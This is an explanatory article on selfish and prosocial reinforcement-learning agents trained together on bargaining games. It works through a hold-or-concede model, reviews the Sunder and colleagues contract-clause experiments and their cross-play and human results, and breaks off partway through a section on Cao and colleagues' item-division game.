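# Selfish and prosocial learning agents trained together: who gains, who concedes and when bargaining fails

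## Two learners, two objectives and one bargain

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to take highly rewarded actions more often. Two agents can learn this way at the same time by bargaining with each other over a pool of items, the clauses of a contract or the price of a good. A designer may reward an agent for its own gains alone or for its partner's gains as well, and the two agents can have different rewards. Because each agent practises with the other, the reward given to one also affects what the other learns.

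A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 40 euros for a bicycle and a buyer would pay anything up to 60. Any price in between leaves both better off, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one. If they fail to agree, the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money. This is called the disagreement outcome. A deal is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one side without making the other side worse off. Every price between 40 and 60 is Pareto-optimal, since a euro saved by the buyer is a euro lost to the seller. Pareto-optimality therefore doesn't determine which of these prices they should choose.

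Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give a definition better suited to learning agents. They define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a pair of strategies such that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if two agents learn independently and settle on fixed, non-random strategies, those strategies form an equilibrium. In a bargaining problem, learning can therefore stop at any of several equilibria, some better for one agent and some better for the other.

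### Payoff and training objective

An agent's payoff is what it actually receives from a deal. Its training objective is the reward that training pushes it to maximise. The two can be the same number, and in a great deal of reinforcement learning they are, but nothing forces them to be. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

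$$R = \alpha \times \text{own payoff} + \beta \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

A selfish agent has weights (1, 0), so its objective is its own payoff. A prosocial agent, in the sense used here, has weights (1, 1), so its objective is the sum of the two agents' payoffs. The agent's owner chooses the weights.

In one game from that paper, two prosocial agents had four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry to divide. The strawberry was worth 9 points to one agent and 10 to the other. The agent that valued it at 9 first asked for it but left it to its partner in its next proposal. Giving up the strawberry lowers that agent's payoff by 9 points but raises its reward by 1.

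Peysakhovich and Lerer use a slightly different formula, which weights the partner's payoff by $\alpha$ and the agent's own by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ both payoffs count equally, so the agent ranks outcomes exactly as a (1, 1) agent does. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid higher values, warning that an agent with $\alpha$ close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair. With $\alpha$ up to 0.5, an agent sacrifices its own payoff only when doing so raises the total.

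The sum is one example of a welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by combining both payoffs into one number. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the sum to measure welfare and the product to measure fairness, because for a given sum the product is largest when the shares are equal. A prosocial agent trained on the sum gets the same reward however that sum is divided.

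### Policy gradients and moving targets

Most of the agents in this literature learn by some form of policy gradient. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities for its possible actions. In practice it's a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Training has to find out which way to nudge those numbers so that the expected reward $J$ goes up. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the standard answer:

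$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k) \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action $a_k$ it took in situation $s_k$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. The formula multiplies this direction by the reward $R$ from the whole episode and averages over many episodes. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm built on this formula, plays an episode, takes a step in the direction the formula gives, and repeats. Every move in a lucrative negotiation becomes more probable, including moves that didn't help, and it takes averaging over thousands of games to separate the useful moves from the rest. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the recent average reward, so that an ordinary result doesn't count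 as a success.

That formula is averaged over episodes, and each episode of a negotiation depends on both agents' policies. Cao and colleagues train each agent on its own objective but compute both objectives from the same episodes. When one agent changes its policy, the same offer from the other earns a different reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes this as the moving target problem, in which one agent's update changes the other's best response. The problem gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies.

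The simplest approach, naive multi-agent RL, ignores the problem. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its partner as part of the environment. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) still uses this approach as its baseline for training language models against each other, in one version with individual rewards and in another with summed rewards. The alternative is opponent shaping, in which an agent's update takes into account how its actions change what its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, 2017) introduced an early method of this kind.

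Peysakhovich and Lerer distinguish two problems that are easily confused. Moving targets can prevent learning from settling, and learning that does settle can reach a wasteful or lopsided outcome. A very small game shows how the second problem arises.

### Hold or concede

Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to hold out for the better share or concede it. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

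| | B holds | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A concedes | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both hold, there is no deal and each gets 0, which is the disagreement outcome. The other three cells are all Pareto-optimal, and the payoffs in each add up to 4. The game is an illustration to make the experiments easier to read, not evidence about what real agents do.

The bargain has an old structure, which game theorists call Chicken or Hawk–Dove. Albrecht and colleagues give a version of Chicken in which two drivers are on a collision course. Each gets 0 if both stay on course and 6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7.

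Let $q$ be the share of games in which the partner holds. A selfish agent that holds gets 3 whenever the partner concedes and nothing otherwise, so $3(1-q)$ on average. If it concedes, it gets 1 against a holder and 2 against a conceder, so $2-q$ on average. The gain from holding is the difference:

$$3(1-q) - (2-q) = 1 - 2q$$

This is positive when $q$ is below one half, so a selfish learner shifts towards holding if its partner holds less than half the time, and towards conceding if its partner holds more often than that.

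If the agent's reward is instead the sum of both payoffs, every deal is worth 4 and a failed deal is worth 0. Conceding guarantees a deal, so it always earns 4. Holding earns $4(1-q)$ on average, where $q$ is the probability that the partner holds. The gain from holding is therefore $-4q$, which is negative if the partner ever holds and zero if it never does.

Both results are special cases of one expression. With general weights the gain from holding is

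$$(\alpha - \beta) - 2(\alpha + \beta)\,q$$

so an agent whose weight on its partner is smaller than the weight on itself still has a reason to hold if the partner holds rarely enough. With weights of 1 and ½, the tipping point is $q = 1/6$. Two such agents are both somewhat prosocial, and they can still end up splitting the surplus 3 to 1, by the mechanism that follows.

### What the three pairings learn

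To see where training leads, let each agent repeatedly shift its rate of holding in proportion to its gain from holding. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed exactly this process for all games with two players and two actions. Write $p$ for A's rate of holding, $q$ for B's, and $\eta$ for the step size. For two selfish agents the updates are

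$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(1 - 2q), \qquad q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(1 - 2p)$$

with both rates kept between 0 and 1. (A policy-gradient learner with a single parameter has the same gain in its average update, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. It moves in the same direction, only more slowly when its policy is close to certain.)

Two selfish agents that both hold exactly half the time have no reason to change, but this balance is unstable. If A starts at 0.52 and B at 0.48, with a step size of 0.1, A holds a little more because B holds less than half the time. B holds a little less because A holds more than half the time, which makes holding better still for A. The gap between them grows by a fifth with every update. After 18 updates, A always holds and gets 3, while B always concedes and gets 1. If A starts at 0.48 and B at 0.52 instead, B gets the 3.

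The agent that starts out holding more often wins, however small the margin. If two agents begin by holding with probabilities 0.90 and 0.88, both hold less often at first, because each faces a partner that nearly always holds. Then the agent that started at 0.90 begins to hold more often again, while the other continues to decline. Their objectives are identical throughout, so a difference in rewards can't explain why one gets three times as much as the other.

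If the starting rates are exactly equal, they stay equal. Both agents end up holding half the time, a quarter of their games end without a deal, and each averages 1.5, which is worse for both than conceding together. Noise in real training breaks such ties. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) examines a Hawk–Dove game with the same even point. Without noise, unequal starts lead to one of the lopsided corners and only equal starts lead to the even point. The paper also simulates noisy learning in which both players start by playing Hawk a tenth of the time, and studies how such pairs still end up in a corner.

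If B is instead trained on the sum, A's update stays the same and B's becomes $q \leftarrow q - 4\eta p$. Both agents again start at one half, with a step size of 0.1. B's rate of holding falls to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. A doesn't move on the first update, but once B's rate is below one half, A does better by holding, and by the seventh update it holds in every game. The selfish agent then gets a payoff of 3 and the prosocial agent gets 1. The outcome is the same whenever the two rates start equal, so in those cases the objectives determine which agent gets more.

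This is exploitation in a fairly exact sense, because A gains from B's repeated concessions, while B gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got with a prosocial partner that also conceded. Nothing in B's training discourages this, since B is rewarded for the sum of the two payoffs, which is already at its maximum of 4.

Even so, the selfish agent doesn't win from every starting point. Suppose A begins by holding in only 10% of games and B in 95%. Because B almost always holds, A quickly stops holding. B's holding then doesn't reduce the pair's total payoff, so B has no reason to stop. B continues to hold in more than 90% of games and collects about 2.9 to A's 1.1. With small steps, this happens whenever $q$ starts above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{2}\,p$, which requires a prosocial agent that initially holds in most games and a selfish agent that rarely does. Two freshly initialised networks are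 unlikely to start this way, but two agents that have already been trained might.

When both agents learn from the sum of their payoffs, each holds less and less often for as long as the other holds at all. Failed deals disappear and the total reaches 4. If the agents start with equal rates of holding, the rates fall together towards zero and the payoffs approach 2 each. But suppose A starts at 0.5 and B at 0.3. B's rate falls faster because A holds more often, and with small steps it reaches zero while A still holds in 40% of games. Learning then stops, because A's holding no longer causes failed deals and changing A's rate would not change the total. A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.6. This gap comes from the starting rates, and neither agent's objective depends on it.

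That indifference depends on the payoffs. In the Chicken game from Albrecht and colleagues, the payoffs total 12 when both drivers swerve and only 9 when one does, so two sum-trained drivers have a strict reason to swerve and will arrive at 6 and 6 from any start. A mixed pair ends at 7 and 2, which leaves the prosocial driver behind and lowers the total by 3, whereas a mixed pair in hold-or-concede doesn't lower the total. A different welfare function can also remove the indifference. If both agents in hold-or-concede learned from the product of their payoffs, conceding together would score 4 and a lopsided deal 3, so conceding would always score higher than holding, and every start would lead to 2 and 2.

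Singh and colleagues proved that, with very small steps, the average payoffs in any such game converge to those of some Nash equilibrium. This guarantee applies only to the game defined by the training objectives, which differs from the game defined by the payoffs when an agent is prosocial. It also leaves open which equilibrium the agents reach, which is what the two sides disagree about in a bargaining problem.

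Whether two selfish learners end up with an unequal deal depends on how they learn as well as on their selfishness. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, studied agents that keep experimenting with actions that look worse, at a rate set by a number called the temperature. Above a critical temperature, only one resting point remains. Putting the payoffs of hold-or-concede into their equations gives a critical temperature of 0.5 for two selfish agents. Above it, both agents settle into holding half the time, so neither gains an advantage and a quarter of the games keep failing. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, found a similar result with a different learning rule. Earlier work had found that two populations playing Hawk–Dove settle into an unequal arrangement from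 almost any start. If players instead revise their choices after looking at just a few past encounters, the populations can settle into a wasteful mixture of the two actions.

### Two holders meet

Everything above concerns agents that face the partner they trained with. After training ends and the policies are frozen, an agent may meet a different partner. The winner of a selfish pair and the selfish agent from a mixed pair both always hold, because their training partners always conceded. If these two play each other, both hold in every game and each gets 0, even though three deals would leave both better off. This deadlock doesn't require either agent to have been badly trained, since each is playing a best response to its training partner.

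Knowing that both agents are selfish isn't enough to predict this, because the loser of a selfish pair always concedes even though it had the same objective as the winner. If we draw one agent at random from each of two such pairs, a quarter of the meetings deadlock, half end at 3 and 1, and a quarter end at 2 and 2. The average payoff per agent is 1.5, compared with 2 inside the original pairs. Such meetings between agents that didn't train together are called cross-play. *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) tested cross-play with networks that negotiated contracts, and selfish agents from different pairs agreed in only 59% of games.

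Letting the two holders learn again may not help them reach a deal. The policy gradient multiplies each update by the reward, and a failed deal has a reward of 0, so two agents that always hold get no learning signal. One of them has to concede by accident and earn its 1 point often enough to learn to repeat it. An agent whose policy is already deterministic will never do this. Cao and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the training objective to encourage this sort of exploration.

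## Selfish and prosocial agents negotiating contract clauses

The 59% agreement rate between selfish strangers comes from an early experiment that Sunder and colleagues at TCS Research in New Delhi presented at a workshop in 2018. They trained two selfish agents together, two prosocial agents together, and one of each. The contracts are short, and the networks are far smaller than the language models that researchers have since trained to bargain. But the scores are easy to compare because the pairings differ only in their rewards, with the same game, network and amount of training.

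### Six clauses and thirty offers

Two agents have a draft contract with six optional clauses and must agree on which ones to include. Each agent has its own value for each clause, a nonzero whole number for what it gains or loses if the clause is included. Each agent's positive values add up to 12 and its negative values add up to −12. An agent's score for a contract is the sum of its values for the included clauses, so it lies between −12 and 12.

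An offer is a string of six bits, one per clause, where 1 includes the clause and 0 leaves it out. A coin flip decides who starts, and the agents then take turns. They have a deal when one of them repeats the offer it has just received. If they reach 30 offers (15 each) without a deal, the negotiation fails. A contract is worth the same whenever they sign it.

In their workshop slides, Sunder and colleagues give this example:

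| Clause | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | −5 | −3 | −4 | 6 | 3 |
| Value to B | 3 | 5 | 4 | −4 | −1 | −7 |

A's favourite contract has clauses 1, 5 and 6, under which A gains 12 points and B loses 5. B's favourite has clauses 1, 2 and 3, under which B gains 12 and A loses 5. In the slides, A and B settle on clauses 1, 3 and 5, for 6 points each.

Sunder and colleagues call a deal optimal if it is Pareto-optimal and both agents score above zero. Of the 64 possible contracts in this example, four qualify. Their scores for A and B are (9, 2), (6, 6), (4, 7) and (1, 11). A prefers the first and B the last, so they have a bargaining problem even if both insist on an optimal deal.

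### How many clauses to flip

An agent makes an offer by flipping bits in its partner's last offer, and each flip adds or removes a clause. A neural network sets only the number of flips, and a fixed rule selects the ones that raise the agent's own score the most. An agent accepts the offer by flipping no bits.

Suppose an agent's values for six clauses are 2, −6, −2, −4, 7 and 3, and its partner offers a contract with clauses 1, 2, 3 and 6. The agent would lose 3 points under that contract. If the network outputs three flips, the rule removes clauses 2 and 3 and adds clause 5. This raises the agent's score by 15 points to 12, the maximum.

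This division of labour makes training easier, because the network picks only a small number (how many bits to flip) instead of one of 64 offers. It also limits prosocial agents, because the rule chooses flips by the agent's own score, whatever its training objective. An agent therefore can't add a clause just because its partner wants it. It can concede only by flipping fewer bits, which leaves more of the partner's offer in place. If the network picks more flips than there are ones that raise the agent's score, the rule has to include flips that lower it. The slides describe the rule as choosing the flips with the largest gain or the smallest loss.

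In Sunder and colleagues' design, the network receives the agent's own values, the partner's latest offer, the agent's previous offer, the turn number and a label of 0 or 1 identifying the agent, but not the partner's values. A recurrent layer with 256 units carries information from one turn to the next. Training uses REINFORCE over 500,000 games, with the running average of past rewards as the baseline and a bonus for randomness that shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001. In the tests, the agent always chooses the number of flips to which the network assigns the highest probability.

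### What each reward pays for

Let $u$ be the points an agent gets from a contract. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{selfish}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if there is a deal} \\ -0.5 & \text{if there is no deal} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{prosocial}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if there is an optimal deal} \\ -0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Sunder and colleagues' prosocial agent is quite different from one trained on the sum of both payoffs. It gets nothing extra for its partner's points. It only needs its partner to end up above zero and the deal to be one that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off. In the slides' example, the four optimal deals are worth 9, 6, 4 and 1 to A, whether A is prosocial or selfish. An agent trained on the sum would score them 11, 12, 11 and 12, so it would prefer 1 point for itself and 11 for B to 9 for itself and 2 for B.

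The formulas suggest two reasons why a prosocial agent would concede more than a selfish one. First, it has less to gain from pushing its partner into a loss. A contract that gives A 12 points and takes 5 from B is the best possible result for a selfish A, but a prosocial A receives the penalty for it. Second, its own losses affect its reward less. If a contract takes 8 points from a selfish agent, its reward reflects the full loss. A prosocial agent gets −0.5 for the same contract, which is also what it gets for no deal, so it never learns in training that refusing is better than signing.

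The size of the penalty is harder to interpret because Sunder and colleagues don't specify whether the training reward uses the same scale as the published scores, which are points divided by 12 and so run from −1 to 1. If it does, a penalty of 0.5 is equivalent to 6 points, and a selfish agent would rather sign a contract that loses it 5 points than have no deal. If the reward is in raw points, a selfish agent does better with no deal than with any losing contract, because even the smallest loss, one point, exceeds the penalty. The slides give each agent a reward of 6 in the example above, which suggests that the reward is in raw points.

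### Scores between training partners

Each agent has a two-letter label, with the first letter for its own training and the second for its partner's. SP is a selfish agent that trained with a prosocial partner, and PS is that partner. After training, Sunder and colleagues had each pair play 30,000 new games. If every game had ended in the optimal deal with the highest total, the agents would have averaged 0.70 each.

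| Pair | Games with a deal | Games with an optimal deal | Optimal share of deals | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP and PP | 96.2% | 82.3% | 85.6% | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| SS and SS | 88.3% | 74.9% | 84.8% | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| SP and PS | 91.9% | 86.7% | 94.4% | 0.73 and 0.55 |

Baseline agents that flip a random number of bits always reach a deal and score 0.25 each, so the fixed rule gives a positive score without any learning. In another baseline, both agents state their favourite contract and then sign the clauses the two contracts share. They reach a deal in 79.5% of games and score 0.50 each.

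In the mixed pair, the selfish agent exploits its prosocial partner, as one would expect from the hold-or-concede game. The selfish agent takes 57% of the joint score, and its partner gets 0.55, about 0.10 less than prosocial agents get from each other.

But the two selfish agents (the SS pair) score almost as unequally as the mixed pair. The stronger one takes 56% of the joint score, and the weaker one gets 0.54, marginally less than the prosocial agent gets with its selfish partner. Being selfish did not protect the weaker agent, and it would be hard to tell from the scores alone which pair contained a prosocial agent.

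The two selfish agents had the same reward, and a coin toss decided who moved first in each game, so neither objectives nor turn order can explain the gap of 0.15. Sunder and colleagues explain it by saying that two stubborn agents can't reach a deal, so one has to compromise. That accounts for the gap but not for which agent loses, and other experiments suggest that this is decided by chance. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two networks to cross a grid without colliding. The starting positions were symmetric and the rewards identical, yet the agent that happened to find the reward first learned to go straight to its target, while the other learned to step aside or wait.

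Their task is navigation, but a similar result holds for bargaining. Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, analysed two identical learners that divide a surplus by making alternating offers. They proved that for some settings of the learning algorithm the pair converges to an unequal equilibrium, and that the starting point and the algorithm's tie-breaking rule determine whether this happens.

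The prosocial pair has the highest joint score, at 1.31 against 1.28 for the mixed pair and 1.23 for the selfish pair, because prosocial agents agree more often. When they sign a contract, they earn about 1.36 between them, slightly less than the 1.39 for each of the other pairs.

### One network with two labels

Sunder and colleagues had agents A and B share all their parameters, so each pair is one network, and only a label in the input indicates which side it is playing. The winner and the loser of the SS pair therefore have the same weights, and the network learned to bargain harder under one label than under the other.

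*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared separate networks with shared ones, using REINFORCE and ten training runs for each. In a game that rewards two agents for choosing different actions, separate networks scored 0.88, a shared network with a label scored 0.64, and a shared network without a label scored 0.50. In the labelled network, updates for one label interfere with updates for the other, which makes it hard for the agents to specialise. When the game rewarded identical actions instead, the labelled network scored 0.91 and the separate networks 0.83.

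These games are fully cooperative, so they offer only suggestive evidence about bargaining. Still, if sharing a network tends to make agents alike, the selfish pair became unequal despite sharing one, and might have become more unequal with separate networks. The prosocial pair's close scores are harder to interpret, because some of that equality could come from the shared network rather than the reward.

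A bigger weakness is that Sunder and colleagues report one set of scores per pairing and no spread over training runs. Their thirty thousand test games measure very precisely how one trained network plays, but not how much the results would change if it were retrained from a different random start. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that the same algorithm can behave very differently between random starts, and that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) argues for ten runs. Later work on negotiation has followed this practice. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Renting, Moerland and colleagues trained their negotiator ten times and plotted 99% confidence intervals, on problems with 200 to 1,000 possible outcomes.

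If chance decides who loses in a selfish pair, it probably also affects the size of the gap. Another run might produce a gap of 0.05 or 0.30, so the exact figure of 0.15 deserves little weight. The selfish agent's advantage over a prosocial one is better supported, because the rewards explain it and it reappears when the agents play strangers.

### A clause that hurts both sides

The mixed pair reached an optimal deal in 86.7% of its games, more than either of the other pairs. It seems odd that adding a selfish agent should make deals more efficient. Sunder and colleagues' explanation is that prosocial agents sometimes offer clauses that hurt themselves. Two prosocial agents can therefore end up signing a clause that is bad for both, whereas a selfish partner would refuse it. They illustrate this with two games played on the same values:

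| Clause | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | −6 | 12 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Value to B | −2 | −6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 12 |

A wants only clause 2 and B wants only clause 6. The only optimal deal includes just these two clauses and gives A 11 points and B 6.

In the game between two prosocial agents, A opened with exactly this contract. B could have accepted, but it flipped two bits instead. It gained 6 points by removing clause 2. No other flip was profitable, so under the rule it made one of the least harmful flips and added clause 4. A also flipped two bits. It restored clause 2 and then had to remove either clause 4 or clause 6, and would lose 1 point either way. It removed clause 6, which B wanted. The agents kept swapping clauses 2 and 6 while clause 4 stayed in. Finally A flipped only one bit, restoring clause 2, and B accepted. The contract gave them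 10 and 5 points, one less each than the opening offer, and under their training objective both would have received the penalty.

The game between a selfish A and a prosocial B ended with the optimal deal after 11 offers. But it doesn't fit Sunder and colleagues' explanation very well, because the selfish agent kept offering harmful clauses itself. It opened with clauses 2, 4 and 6, the same flawed contract that the prosocial pair had signed. Each of its first four offers included either clause 3 or clause 4, both of which hurt both sides. The prosocial agent rejected all four and answered the first three with five flips each, producing contracts under which A would have lost 11 points.

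The harmful clauses disappeared because of how many bits each agent flipped. A flipped three every time. When B eventually reduced its flips to three and offered clauses 4 and 6, A's three flips happened to produce A's favourite contract, clause 2 alone. B added clause 6 and A accepted. An agent's favourite contract never contains a clause that hurts it, so if one agent reaches its favourite and the other then adds only what it wants most, no clause is left that hurts both. A clause that hurts both can survive if the agents compromise between their favourites, because neither happens to flip it.

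One game can't establish that this is the general mechanism, but the tables also give evidence against the idea that selfish agents simply filter out bad clauses. If they did, two selfish agents should do very well together, but only 84.8% of their deals were optimal, about the same as for two prosocial agents. When the SP agent negotiated with a PP agent it hadn't trained with, 71.1% of deals were optimal. The mixed pair's efficiency looks more like something those two agents learned together than a benefit of mixing objectives.

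### Cross-play and the ranking of selfishness

Sunder and colleagues then tested the agents in cross-play, again with 30,000 games per combination.

| Agents | Games with a deal | Optimal share of deals | Average number of offers | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS and SP | 59.0% | 94.6% | 26.5 | 0.48 and 0.42 |
| SS and PP | 90.0% | 77.5% | 24.0 | 0.75 and 0.44 |
| SP and PP | 90.4% | 71.1% | 24.6 | 0.71 and 0.45 |
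| SS and PS | 93.0% | 74.6% | 11.9 | 0.70 and 0.50 |
| PS and PP | 98.0% | 63.9% | 9.9 | 0.68 and 0.51 |

(These scores must count a failed game as 0 and not as −0.5. With a penalty for each failure, SS and SP could average 0.90 between them only if their signed contracts were worth about 2.2 in total, and the maximum is 2.)

Every combination earns less in total than any of the pairs that trained together, but for different reasons. SS and SP earn less because they often fail to agree. They use nearly all 30 offers, and 41% of their games end without a deal. The contracts they do sign are almost always optimal and worth about 1.53 in total. That is more than the 1.40 available in an average game, so they probably reach a deal mainly when their interests are compatible.

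PS and PP have the opposite problem. They agree in 98% of games, after only ten offers, but more than a third of their contracts are not optimal. The agents seem to lack a shared way of finding a good contract. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) say that agents that adapt to each other develop a "secret handshake", a convention that a new partner doesn't know. To avoid this, they train their agent to fly a simulated lunar lander with partners whose policies no longer change.

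The contract game shows signs of such conventions. Each pair of training partners used certain sequences of flip counts far more often than others. To check whether this was all the pairs had learned, Sunder and colleagues made them repeat one fixed sequence in every game regardless of the clause values, and tested each of the 20 most common sequences this way. No single sequence did as well as the agents' free choices, so the agents do respond to their values, but they do so using a pattern of flips they learned with one particular partner.

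SS beats all the other agents, SP beats both prosocial agents, and PS beats PP. Sunder and colleagues interpret this ranking as an order of selfishness and point out that the margins are consistent with it. SS beats SP by 0.06, PS by 0.20 and PP by 0.31, so its lead grows as the opponent becomes more generous. In their reading, training with a selfish partner makes an agent tougher even if its own reward doesn't change.

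The evidence for this is better for the prosocial agents than for the selfish ones. PS and PP have the same reward formula, but PS still beats PP by 0.17, nearly as much as the 0.18 by which SP beats PS, where the rewards do differ. Training with a selfish partner also helps against selfish opponents, since PS gets 0.50 against the SS agent and PP gets 0.44.

The lead of SS over SP is much less convincing. Training a pair with the same reward produces two agents, and Sunder and colleagues used the higher-scoring one for cross-play. This choice hardly matters for the PP pair, whose scores were 0.01 apart. But the two SS agents were 0.15 apart, more than twice the margin that supposedly shows SS to be more selfish than SP. If the weaker SS agent had played instead, the order could easily have been reversed.

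The same choice affects the 59% agreement rate. Both agents in that match had done better than their training partners, like the two holders in the hold-or-concede game. The weaker SS agent would probably have reached a deal with SP more often, so the 59% figure may understate how often selfish agents in general reach a deal.

### An agent that borrows from all four

Selfish agents win most often but fail to agree with each other, so Sunder and colleagues also built what they call a meta agent. On every turn it sends one of the offers that SS, SP, PS and PP would make, and a separate network learns which one to choose. The meta agent's reward is the sum of its own score and its opponent's, so it is prosocial in the stronger sense, unlike the individual prosocial agents. It trained against the four already trained agents, selected at random and with their weights frozen, so this is not concurrent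 training.

The meta agent reached a deal with SS in 86.3% of games, compared with 59% for SP. It did this by accepting the smaller share. It scored 0.54 to SS's 0.66 and 0.55 to SP's 0.71, nearly the same as those agents' own training partners scored against them. It beat PS by 0.14 and PP by 0.03. These results fit a reward that counts only the total.

The meta agent asked for a lot at first and became generous before time ran out, choosing its offers in much the same order against all four opponents. According to Sunder and colleagues, it started with SP's selfish offers, moved on to those of PS and PP as the negotiation continued, and never used SS. They suggest that it takes several offers to work out an opponent's type, so a single schedule that works reasonably well against everybody is easier to learn.

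### Thirty-eight human players

Finally, 38 of the researchers' colleagues played against the five agents, with three games planned against each. The researchers told them to maximise their score but rewarded them for every game in which they outscored the agent.

| Agent | Games with a deal | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals in which the agent scored more | Deals in which the person scored more |
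|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 36.7% | 51.1% |
| PS | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 40.2% | 52.2% |
| SS | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| SP | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68.5% | 20.6% |
| Meta agent | 88.3% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 47.0% | 44.6% |

Sunder and colleagues conclude that the selfish agents outscore people most of the time, but this is true only of games that end in a deal. The percentages are consistent with totals of 94 to 103 games per agent, fewer than the 114 planned, if wins are counted only among the agreed games. By that count, SP outscored its human opponent in 50 of 101 games, and another 28 ended without a deal. The reward may have contributed to these failures, because a person about to accept the smaller share lost no prize by refusing.

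The meta agent and the human players won about equally often, and the paper also concludes from this that the agent emulates human behaviour reasonably well. That doesn't follow, because two negotiators can win equally often with completely different styles, and PS tied with people on average score even though nobody designed it to resemble them.

The agents' own scores range only from 0.57 to 0.61, and with about a hundred games per agent, differences that small could easily be luck. The people's scores vary more, from 0.39 to 0.62. Against these players, a selfish agent got its owner little or no more than a prosocial one did, and it won mainly because the person on the other side ended up with less.

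## Dividing items with and without talk

Agents in the contract game could communicate only by making another offer. Cao and colleagues also let their agents send messages, and varied whether each agent could see its partner's offers, its partner's messages, both or neither. Their prosocial agents learned from the sum of both payoffs, unlike those in the contract game.

### Three kinds of item and two channels

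Each game has a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with at most five of each. Each agent has its own value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10 points apiece, and can't see its partner's values. The two agents take turns, starting with Agent A. On its turn, an agent can accept its partner's latest proposal or make a new one, stating how many of each item it wants and leaving the rest to its partner. Once an agent accepts a proposal, both get exactly what it specifies. If they run out of turns before agreeing, both get nothing.

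A message is a short string of symbols, such as 3 3 3 3 3 3, that has no meaning when training starts and does not bind the sender. When only the message channel is open, agents still make proposals and the game enforces the last one, but the partner has to accept or refuse it without seeing it.

In one game between two selfish agents that could see each other's proposals, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry.

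| | Pepper | Cherry | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Value to B | 8 | 3 | 2 |

A opened by asking for four strawberries, though there was only one. B's first proposal was worth 30 points to A and 38 to B. A countered with a division worth 52 to A and 21 to B. B then asked for one cherry fewer than before, which made its offer worth 37 to A and 35 to B, and the game ended on that proposal. Their combined score was 72, close to the maximum of 77.

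### Who makes the last offer

Suppose every game has a limit of ten turns, with A moving on the odd turns and B on the even ones. A proposal from B on turn 10 is useless because A has no turn left to accept it, so B's only useful options are to accept or refuse what A proposed on turn 9. If A asked for nearly everything, B gets a little by accepting and nothing by refusing. Game theorists call this an ultimatum game, and a selfish B that reasons correctly will accept. A's advantage comes entirely from the order of turns, so it would exist even if both agents had identical objectives. With a limit of nine turns, B would have the advantage instead.

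To weaken this advantage, Cao and colleagues picked the limit at random for each game, from 4 to 10 turns. A short calculation shows how much that should help. Let two selfish bargainers divide a pie of size 1, with all seven limits equally likely and neither side knowing which applies. Let $V_t$ be the share that the agent moving on turn $t$ can expect from making a proposal, and $s_t$ the probability that there is a turn $t+1$. On that next turn the partner could expect $V_{t+1}$ from making its own proposal, so it will accept any offer worth at least that much. Therefore

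$$V_t = s_t\,(1 - V_{t+1}), \qquad V_{10} = 0$$

Working backwards from turn 10 gives $V_1 = 4/7$, so A gets 57% and B gets 43%. When both know that the limit is ten, A gets nearly 100%. The 4/7 is the probability that the limit is even, since four of the seven possible limits are. A benefits from an even limit because A then makes the last proposal that B can still accept.

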